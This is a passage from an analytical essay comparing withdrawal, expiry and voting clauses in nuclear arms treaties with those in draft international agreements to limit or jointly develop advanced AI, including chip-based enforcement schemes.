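A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its "supreme interests". This wording comes from the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. The withdrawing state must explain the events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it judges its own reasons, and the treaty sets no penalty for leaving.

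North Korea gave three months' notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded to inspect two sites. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice period ended, during talks with the United States that led to a 1994 agreement to freeze its reactors. When that agreement collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice. Many governments disputed this reading of the notice period, and the parties to the treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea is still a member. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

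The notice period gave negotiators time to deal with North Korea in 1993, much as the waiting period did when the United States threatened to leave the postal union, but it gave them almost none in 2003. North Korea was a weak state whose alternative to membership improved because it was acquiring one kind of weapon. Its case therefore shows less about a founder's decline than about a treaty's inability to keep a member that has a secret alternative.

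### American exits from the ABM and INF treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that each side would build fewer missiles if it knew its missiles could get through. The treaty had no expiry date, but the two sides had to review it every five years, and either could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

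The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was a bargain between near-equals, the United States and the Soviet Union. By 2001 Russia's economy was a small fraction of America's, and the United States wanted defenses against smaller states such as North Korea. Russia refused to amend the treaty, so President Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia called this a mistake and then abandoned START II, a treaty that had not taken effect. The two countries still signed a new agreement on warhead numbers in May 2002. A withdrawal clause let the stronger party leave without a wider break in relations, but Russia's weakness probably did more than the clause to limit its reaction.

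The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 of them. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile, and Russia denied it. American officials also worried about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of such missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left in August.

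With a clause like the naval escalator, the United States might have deployed a limited number of missiles in Asia while keeping the ban in Europe. A regional ban would have been difficult to maintain because the missiles are mobile, and it would not have addressed the complaint about Russia. In 2007 the United States and Russia had jointly invited other states to adopt the ban, but China had little reason to give up missiles that its rivals in the treaty could not match on land.

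### New START and what followed

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) gives its limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Its original term was ten years from February 2011, and the parties could extend it once, for up to five years. They extended it in February 2021, days before it would have expired.

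New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. An American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit in 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly for part of that year. The limits therefore seem to have roughly held for some time after the two sides lost the means to check them, though neither side could be sure.

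In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Because the parties had already used their one extension, any further binding limit needed a new agreement. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026, Fox News). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but also describes both as apparently ready to deploy more weapons.

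Trump wants the next nuclear arms treaty to include China. According to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026), China refuses because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have. The dispute resembles the one at the London naval conference in 1936. A ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads for all three countries would let China build more while holding the United States and Russia where they are. Limits proportional to present arsenals would keep China in third place, as the Washington ratios kept Japan.

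### Comparing the clauses

| Clause | Change or dispute it had to deal with | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Washington review provisions | Japan's demand for parity | Neither absorbed the shift nor delayed the break |
| Washington termination on two years' notice | Japan's demand for parity | Gave the break a legal form, with warning |
| London 1930 escalator clause | Small excesses in the last weeks | Gave them a legal form |
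| London 1936 escalator clause | Japanese building outside the treaty | Absorbed part of the change and delayed the end of the size limits |
| NPT's 25-year first term | Uncertainty about a permanent bargain | Absorbed the uncertainty, but left the ranks fixed |
| NPT withdrawal clause | North Korea's weapons program | Helped delay the break in 1993, gave it a disputed legal form in 2003 |
| ABM withdrawal clause | America's lead over Russia | Gave the break a legal form |
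| INF withdrawal clause | Alleged Russian cheating and Chinese missiles | Gave the break a legal form |
| New START's single extension | Lack of a successor treaty | Delayed the end by five years |

No clause in the table changed a limit in a rising member's favor against the leading state's wishes. Japan did best in 1930, when the powers were bargaining over classes of ship they had not yet limited. Adding these classes gave them something to trade, whereas reopening the old ratio meant one side had to lose.

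Withdrawing legally still had some value when it gave the other members time to respond. A battleship took about four years to build. Seven years passed between Japan's notice in December 1934 and the *Yamato*'s entry into service in December 1941, and the United States used much of that time to build ships of its own. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which offers little protection when a member can prepare a weapon before it leaves. The United States tested a formerly banned type of missile within 16 days of the treaty's end.

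## Draft AI agreements and their terms for expiry, exit, votes and membership

The United States used its lead in satellites to found Intelsat, and some writers on AI have proposed something similar on a larger scale. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler suggested that whoever holds a temporary lead in AI could use it to build security arrangements that would outlast the lead. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more political version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would move ahead in AI, keep key resources such as advanced chips from its rivals, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation.

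In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) classify Amodei's plan as one to "race ahead while slowing opponents". They reject all such plans because they think nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI share human values. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reports that Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the head of Google DeepMind both supported a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

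Three later drafts contain treaty terms, which neither Drexler nor Amodei wrote. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Finke assumes a similar limit and focuses on how it should end.

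The third draft is a plan to build advanced AI jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the proposed halt.

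| Term | Finke | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parties | NATO members and China (an assumption) | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and eight allies, then others |
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two more | Unlimited | Interim, with final terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |
| Review | A new body proposes conditions for relaxing the limit | A conference every three years | The talks on final terms |
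| Leaving | Four months' notice, or no right to leave if no outsider could catch up | Twelve months' notice, surrender of large chip clusters, continued exposure to attack | No withdrawal clause |
| Decisions | The parties must agree on the conditions | Consensus of an Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Votes by equity, with 52% for the United States |
| Amendment | Not specified | Consensus of the Executive Council | Two thirds of the votes |

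### When the terms end

Finke's five-year term is a sunset clause. During the term, the parties would set up an organization to propose conditions for safely raising the limit on training. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

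The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, the forerunner of the Montreal Protocol. The convention committed states to research on the ozone layer before they accepted any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

Finke rates ways of ending an agreement on four criteria and gives most weight to accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks whether the danger has passed. A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy but high on precedent and on how easily the parties can verify it. The new organization is supposed to make up for this weakness, but can do so only if the parties accept its proposals.

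Scher and colleagues propose a halt with no end date. They suggest governments might lift it once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI control, experts agree that the methods work, and a globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously. Every member of the Executive Council would have to consent to lifting it, so either the United States or China could prolong it.

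The two drafts therefore favor different states if talks fail. If a limit lapses after five years, the state that expects to do best in an open race can get what it wants by refusing every proposal. The coffee exporters, by contrast, all stood to lose from a lapse. The state that gains most from the halt benefits from refusing if the limit continues indefinitely.

Forethought's draft sets a deadline for final terms but no consequence for missing it. The members would have to replace the interim terms by 2037 if AGI arrived in 2032, or by 2045 if it arrived in 2043. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. If talks failed and the interim terms stayed in force, the United States would keep its majority, as it would have done in Intelsat.

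A fixed limit on computation also allows more capable systems over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit five years after signing would achieve as much as one 243 times larger at signing. Finke accepts that capabilities would keep improving under the limit. Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research behind the improvement and let the head of their technical body lower the limit in an emergency. That change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

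### How a member could leave

Both halt agreements let a member withdraw because of extraordinary events, as the NPT does. Their notice terms differ because the other members could do different things about a country outside each agreement.

Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has been far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit, and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months. If the notice period were also four months, a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free to respond just as the outsider finished building. With twelve months' notice, the outsider could train for about eight months while the member was still bound.

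Scher and colleagues can allow the longer period because their draft would let parties stop an outsider from finishing a forbidden project. Any party with credible evidence of such a project, inside or outside the agreement, could take "protective actions", ranging from cyberattacks and seizing chips to military strikes, which they treat as a last resort. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Finke assumes that the parties have no reliable means of stopping one another and comply mainly to protect their reputations, so members need to be able to leave quickly.

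The short notice period is a drawback if the leading member withdraws. That member could keep running existing models on its own chips, as the agreement allows, prepare a large training run in advance, and start it the day its notice expired. The other members would have had four months to respond, compared with six under the INF Treaty.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a poor precedent for omitting the clause, since it had one and Japan used it.

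Omitting the withdrawal clause wouldn't remove every legal way out either. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars withdrawal from a treaty without such a clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a member may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances if the original circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining duties. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could meet this test. The same law would apply to Forethought's project, whose draft treaty has no withdrawal clause.

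During the twelve months, a state leaving the halt agreement would have to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025. Officials from the remaining members would supervise, and the state would still be exposed to protective actions afterwards. These terms would remove the advantage of leaving, which the withdrawal clauses in the nuclear treaties weren't designed to do. But a government determined to leave could ignore the terms.

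### Votes in a joint project

Forethought's draft ties votes to equity. The United States would get 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The draft reserves 10 percent for countries that haven't attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could also buy equity, but without votes.

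Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, and include choosing the company that builds the AI, deciding when to release a model, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, and amending the treaty. On paper, the United States would need nearly 15 percentage points of the vote from other members to reach two thirds.

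That protection depends on who buys the equity on sale. If companies bought all 23 points, only 77 would carry votes, and the American share would rise to 52/77, or 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. The American share could also be that high on the first day, before any of the 23 points were sold. It is also unclear whether the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing carry votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members.

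| Who holds the 23 points on sale | If the 10 reserved points have votes | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52 of 100 (52.0%) | 52 of 90 (57.8%) |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | 52 of 67 (77.6%) |

In the lower left cell, the United States would fall below two thirds if countries bought a little more than one of the 23 points. If the reserved points have no votes, countries would have to buy more than 11.

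Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second test that would solve this problem: a major decision would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore always need five partners. The draft treaty text omits this test. Under the text alone, with companies holding the 23 points, the United States could amend the treaty by itself, including to postpone the date for final terms.

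The result would reverse if a major decision needed two thirds of all equity, including the shares without votes. It would then need 66.7 of the 77 percentage points that could be voted. The United States couldn't reach that alone, and the other eight founders could block any major decision by voting together. Negotiators would need to specify whether non-voting shares count toward the total, because that choice can give the United States full control or leave it dependent on its allies.

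The draft gives later members less protection. The nine founders hold 67 percent, just above two thirds, so they can pass any major decision when they all agree. All other members combined would have 33 percent, a third of a percentage point short of a veto. Unlike Intelsat's later shares, which followed actual use, these shares wouldn't change as a member's contribution to AI grew. A member whose economy doubled in size would have to buy equity offered for sale or wait for the final terms to get a larger share.

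### Two vetoes in a halt

Scher and colleagues give each member of their Executive Council a veto over any decision of the Council or of the technical body that runs the agreement, instead of using vote shares. Other parties may propose amendments and attend the review conferences, but the Council doesn't have to adopt their proposals. Scher and colleagues argue that having few decision-makers makes the agreement more flexible.

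The vetoes would make it harder to enforce the agreement against the two leading states. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus in the Council, so China and the United States could each block such an inspection on their own territory. The same rule seems to let either of them prevent a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two governments run their own verification, with access to everything the technical body learns. Each could therefore catch the other cheating even if the other blocked a formal finding.

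Medium-sized training runs, from 10^22 operations up to the size at which runs are banned, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. This would give each government a check on the other's research, but it would also let them hold up projects in every other member state. Other states might accept that while the two were far ahead, but resent it if that lead shrank.

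### Who may join

The nine founders in Forethought's proposal are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries with important roles in making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The founders would invite other countries, including China, to join later. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but isn't a founder, because its presence might keep China out. It could join under the name it uses at the WTO.

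Non-members in good standing would get part of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade. States could therefore choose among three levels of participation and move between them without a new treaty. But deciding whether a non-member is in good standing and turning away a willing applicant both count as major decisions, which the founders could pass without anyone else's support.

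Only parties to the halt agreement would get its benefits, since states outside it couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Any state may join, but it would get a seat on the Executive Council only if both the United States and China agreed. The drafters expect that other states with power over AI development may get seats. A rising state's best chance of getting one would probably come before it signed, when it could refuse to join without a seat.

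Finke points out a similar source of leverage. If the parties agreed to lift a halt only after creating a joint AI project that a named state had to join, that state could keep the halt in force by staying out. Russia gained its power over the Kyoto Protocol in much the same way.

A joint project could itself shorten the founder's lead by spreading knowledge. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. One participant in an online discussion of Forethought's history of Intelsat suggested that an AI project could share much less, giving each founder only an encrypted part of its models. The summary of the later plan includes this idea, and six of the nine founders would be needed to combine the parts.

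### If the founder's lead disappeared

Under Finke's terms, the loss of the American lead would change nothing at first, because the same limit binds everyone. It would matter in the fifth year, when each government would judge the proposed conditions knowing more about its chances in an open race. A United States that had fallen behind would have good reason to extend the limits, but it would need the new leader's consent.

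The expiry date could also speed up the race the agreement is meant to delay. Developers who expected no renewal could spend the five years preparing for the day the limits ended, and governments and companies would know exactly when to lobby. Finke recognizes both dangers but replies that the parties could broaden the limits to cover such preparations, though this would make them harder to enforce, and that a fixed term can serve as a stopgap while experts work out something better. This is a reasonable case for a short first agreement, but the parties would still face the hardest bargain when it expired.

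Under the halt agreement, the United States would give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues openly list among the drawbacks. Since the United States and China would have equal vetoes from the start, neither would need new terms when the gap between them closes. The agreement would be harder to sustain if a third state became as capable as those two, or if one of them declined but kept its veto, as some permanent members of the Security Council have.

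The most serious objection is that nobody could make the United States or China surrender its chips, and that an attack on either could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to leaving are difficult in practice and mention North Korea, which sanctions didn't stop. They argue that spelling out the threat of force makes it a better deterrent. They also describe stronger measures that their draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each government permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.

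These measures would be more convincing than a promise to hand over chips, because they would work without the departing member's cooperation. But both governments would have to install them while they still trusted the bargain. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough about the risks in 2025 to agree to a halt, and suggest building up to one in stages, starting with joint declarations, secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs.

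If America lost its lead in AI, it would still hold 52 percent of the votes in the joint project. An ally that had overtaken it would be contributing more to the project than its votes reflected, and would have to wait for the final terms. If the new leader were outside the project, the members' main threat, exclusion, would be much weaker, because a country with better AI of its own has little to fear from being excluded. It could also offer other countries the same trade on better terms.

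Forethought's summary includes physical guarantees for the years before that. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. The switches would make America's promises to its allies more credible, because the US government would have more to lose if it tried to seize the project after AGI arrived. But they would also give a small founder much more power than its votes do. The draft treaty mentions where the data centers would be but leaves out the switches.

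Many countries would ask why one state should have majority control over a technology that might decide their future. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, argues that the United States is probably essential to any such project and wouldn't accept a smaller share. Most of the world would be underrepresented, but the likely alternative is that the United States develops AGI without foreign partners. Its allies may have more bargaining power than they did over satellites, because the United States depends more on them for AI. They could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets or build a rival project.

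MacAskill also admits that the United States might refuse the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own a fixed part of the project's chips and could destroy only its own. Since writing the draft, he has become more doubtful that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have modest effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the organization doesn't currently plan to take most of this work further.

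### Open investment instead of a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a very different way to share control. One or more companies would develop AGI with shareholders from many countries, under rules set by the host government. The plan includes stronger corporate governance, protection against expropriation, and international agreements where they are desirable and feasible. Bostrom describes the present situation as an imperfect version of this model. He offers the model for comparison with other options rather than out of strong conviction.

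Such a system would need no expiry date or withdrawal clause for its investors, who could join by buying shares and leave by selling them. If the lead passed to a company in another country, they could move their money there. Ownership would follow a power shift faster than any voting formula in the treaties, but regulation would not, because each company would remain under the laws of its host country. Foreign governments that had bought shares to gain a say in the leading company could find that it no longer led.

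Investors also have to trust the host not to seize the company once it becomes powerful. Suppose foreigners own 40 percent of a company worth $1 trillion. If its value rises to $10 trillion, the host's gain from taking their shares rises from $400 billion to $4 trillion, while the damage to its reputation may grow much less. This is the commitment problem again, with the host as the rising party. *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a post on LessWrong, summarizes Bostrom's answer that existing property rights have held up well in practice, unlike newly designed institutions. That is a good argument for ordinary businesses, but governments have much less of a record of respecting foreign shareholders in a company whose product could give them a decisive military advantage.

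## How the features would work as a national lead in AI fades

The draft agreements would give their members months or years to respond to a change in power, but the American lead in AI models is only months long. Epoch AI, a research organization, rates models on an index that combines many tests. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

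For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and finds how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

Newer evidence is less direct. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between the countries may have narrowed too. But the best open-weight models scored an average of 8 index points below the best closed ones, and Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points represent about seven months of progress rather than four.

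The result depends partly on how the analyst handles gaps between releases. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that an analyst can use the American model with the next higher score, use the one with the next lower score, or fit smooth lines to both countries' scores.

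By contrast, Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with an American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Even a gap that small can represent months of progress, since 2.7 percent of a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index is about 4 points, or three and a half months. But Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI's ranking. To make a clause depend on the size of the lead, negotiators would have to choose a test in advance, and each government would know which test favored it.

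There is no official count of each country's computing capacity, but estimates for individual models suggest a large American advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, about 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It labels both figures speculative and lists no figure for many leading American models.

A national total would also depend on which country's capacity includes a rented chip. Chinese firms have rented advanced chips in data centers abroad, and the US Commerce Department restricted this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, that Chinese firms had ordered few of them, and that China's own chips were probably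 many years behind. He was defending American policy, so his assessment isn't independent.

A country that has enough chips can put them to use quickly. Finke based his notice period on the four-month record, and he also cites a planned build time of 12 months for the fastest gigawatt-scale data center.

### US–China talks since September 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

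They left the details of the channel open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In a vaguer account from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination to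 keep AI under human control, without mentioning military operations.

These understandings do not limit AI development, so there is no limit for an escape clause, expiry date or voting rule to change. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thought that Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, a shrinking lead could make the talks both harder and more necessary.

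### AI speeds and treaty clocks

The earlier drift rule shows how fast an AI agreement might have to change. If a member's fair share moves 2 percentage points a month and the member will tolerate a gap of 10 points, the members have to reset the terms within five months. If they reviewed the terms only every five years, the member would leave or force a change long before the review. The monthly figure is invented, because nobody has measured how a lead in AI translates into bargaining power.

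| Clock | Length |
|---|---|
| Fastest completed build of a leading data center | About 4 months |
| Time to reset terms at a drift of 2 points a month | 5 months |
| Average American lead on Epoch AI's index | 7 months |
| Fastest planned build at gigawatt scale | 12 months |
| Notice period in Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| Notice period in the INF Treaty | 6 months |
| Notice period in the proposed US–China halt | 12 months |
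| Review interval in the proposed halt | 3 years |
| Review interval in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 years |

Even Finke's four months is short notice for a treaty. Most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied require longer notice, and four months would be at the 28th percentile.

Frequent renegotiation would be a heavy burden. If each round costs the members 36, as in the earlier example, talks every five months would cost about 86 a year, while talks every five years would cost about 7. As in that example, a schedule that adjusts the shares automatically would allow more time between talks, even if its forecast were somewhat wrong.

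Political leaders can move faster than treaty conferences. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of 2026, and they planned a fourth for mid-December. Such meetings are frequent enough for a five-month clock, but they depend on two people. Trump, who had two years left in office, told Xi that he expected no problems while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

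### What votes could follow

Finke judges the conditions for ending a halt partly by how accurate and verifiable they are. The same tests apply to a formula for allocating votes, which also must not reward the race that the members want to slow. The ratings below are inferences, because no AI agreement has used any of these measures.

| Basis for votes | Does it follow power? | Can other members check it? | Does it reward racing? |
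|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Partly | Yes, apart from hidden chips | Strongly |
| Spending | Weakly | Only with access to company and military accounts | Yes |
| Benchmark scores | Fairly well for released models | With difficulty | Yes |
| Safety or inspection work | No | Amounts yes, quality less so | No |

Computing capacity is the easiest of these to count, because chips are physical and few factories make them. But a member could gain votes by buying more chips. Suppose one state has 70 units of capacity and another has 30. If the second adds 10 units, its share rises from 30 to about 36 percent. The first would have to add more than 23 units to get back to 70 percent, so both would have an incentive to build.

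Computing capacity is also only a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation as training Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and Kimi scored 145.

Spending is a worse measure. Prices and wages differ between countries, and a government could raise its vote share by overpaying a domestic supplier.

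Benchmark scores come closer to what matters, but they are imprecise. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for GPT-5.2 runs from about 149 to 157. That is equal to seven months of progress at the usual pace, which is also the average gap between the countries. Members could also train models to score well on the test, or keep their best models secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says that limits based on capability tests would be technically quite difficult, because the tests would have to withstand deliberate manipulation.

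Giving members votes for safety work would reward what they want from one another. The regime could base these votes on how many inspectors a member provides, how much it pays into a shared fund, or how many of its data centers are open to inspection. However, a state with 40 percent of the world's capacity and 10 percent of these votes would still have good reason to leave.

As a compromise, the formula could count only the computing capacity that a member opens to inspection, up to a ceiling. With a ceiling of 50 units, a state with 80 units could get no more than 50 units' worth of votes, and a state that opened half of its 40 units would get 20 units' worth. Members could then gain votes by opening facilities. The formula would still encourage them to build up to the ceiling, but building beyond it would gain them no votes.

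The leading states may reject any formula that could leave them in a minority. Aarne and Petrie note that a winning majority could write rules to slow down the chips or models that one country uses. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it, which is one more than Aarne and Petrie's formula gives. For example, it needs 34 votes to block a rule that requires 67 out of 100. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto instead, so they focus on agreements among a few "approvers" who must all consent to each change.

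### Rules built into chips

Aarne and Petrie describe a way for the approvers to change the rules together without relying on each government to carry out the change. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a separate, tamper-protected processor to an AI chip. The processor could give other governments proof of what the chip has been doing. It could also block certain tasks, such as training a model above an agreed size before the model has passed safety checks.

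To change the rules, all the approvers would have to cryptographically sign an update. Each update would expire after, for example, three months, and a chip would then stop working unless it had received a new update or an extension. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of approvers could extend the current rules if they couldn't all agree on new ones. This system would combine a sunset clause with a veto, and could keep pace with a five-month clock.

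The risks would depend on how many signatures an extension needed. If one were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for chips in a hidden data center. If an extension needed two of three approvers, any two could threaten to withhold their signatures unless the third made concessions. If it needed all three, each could make that threat alone.

The threat of a shutdown would also affect the approvers unequally. If one state used 70 percent of the chips and another 30, a shutdown would initially idle more than twice as much capacity in the first. This suggests that the lagging state would have more leverage while the gap was wide and less as it caught up. Letting a majority extend the rules indefinitely would instead favor whichever state did best under them.

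If states don't trust each other's engineers, each bloc could design its own security processor, and the chip would stop if the two gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think governments might accept this even if it raised the overhead from 5 to 10 percent.

In April 2025, flexHEGs were still a proposal with several unproven parts. The paper expresses doubt that designs made for ordinary commercial use would be secure enough for rival governments. Tamper-proof enclosures are harder to verify than software because the science of physical protection is less mature. A chip may also be unable to detect a dangerous task, since the danger often depends on what someone later does with the result. Governments would also need to track or retire powerful chips made without the new hardware.

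Inspections of finished chips would be more likely to catch large frauds than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one chip in a thousand in detail. If someone had compromised 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The chance would be 95 percent with 3,000 compromised chips but only 0.1 percent with one, and one compromised chip may be enough to steal a powerful model.

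The worst failure would be for one state to find a flaw in the software, free its own chips from the rules, and then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to major states. They tend to prefer an agreement in which chips only report what they do, because the other members could respond as soon as they detected a violation.

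The argument rests on a simple model of two rival states. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to the agreement. If either breaks it, a race follows. The winner gets W and the loser gets nothing, but there is a chance c of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Let p be the chance that the first state to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if W(1 − c)p < 1. With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, it is stable as long as p is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps p near one half.

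Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement preserves the existing balance of power, so their model does not include a fading lead. Adding one makes the agreement less stable. If the leader expects the agreement to be worth only 0.8 to it as its position declines, it will defect once p reaches 0.59. A rival that expects to gain from the agreement will be more patient, so the current leader is the most likely to defect.

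### Escape clauses when a short breach has lasting effects

An escape clause works best when a member can suspend a rule and later return to where it was, but an AI model trained during a suspension remains useful after the suspension ends. A state running 100,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would complete about 3 × 10^26 operations during a three-month suspension of a training limit. That is roughly 300 times the limit in the proposed US–China halt.

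In the earlier tariff example, a price of 12 for using the clause was high enough to deter a government in ordinary years and still below 25, the value of staying in the regime. If a forbidden training run instead gave a state an extra 6 a year permanently, that gain would be worth 6/(1 − 5/6) = 36 at the same discount factor of 5/6. The price would have to be above 36 to prevent routine use and below 25 to stop the state from cheating, so no price would work.

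If rivals caught up after seven months, the same run would be worth only about 3.5, and a price of 12 would be enough. An escape clause for AI is therefore safer when leads are short, and easiest to abuse when a model could help its owner stay ahead.

The members could narrow the clause to uses with little lasting effect, such as running existing models to defend against a cyberattack. They could also require a state that trained a new model to give the others access to it. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would let other states run a shared model privately without being able to copy it. Enforcing the access requirement automatically would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, so the members would probably have to rely on threats of retaliation.

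### Three ways the lead could change

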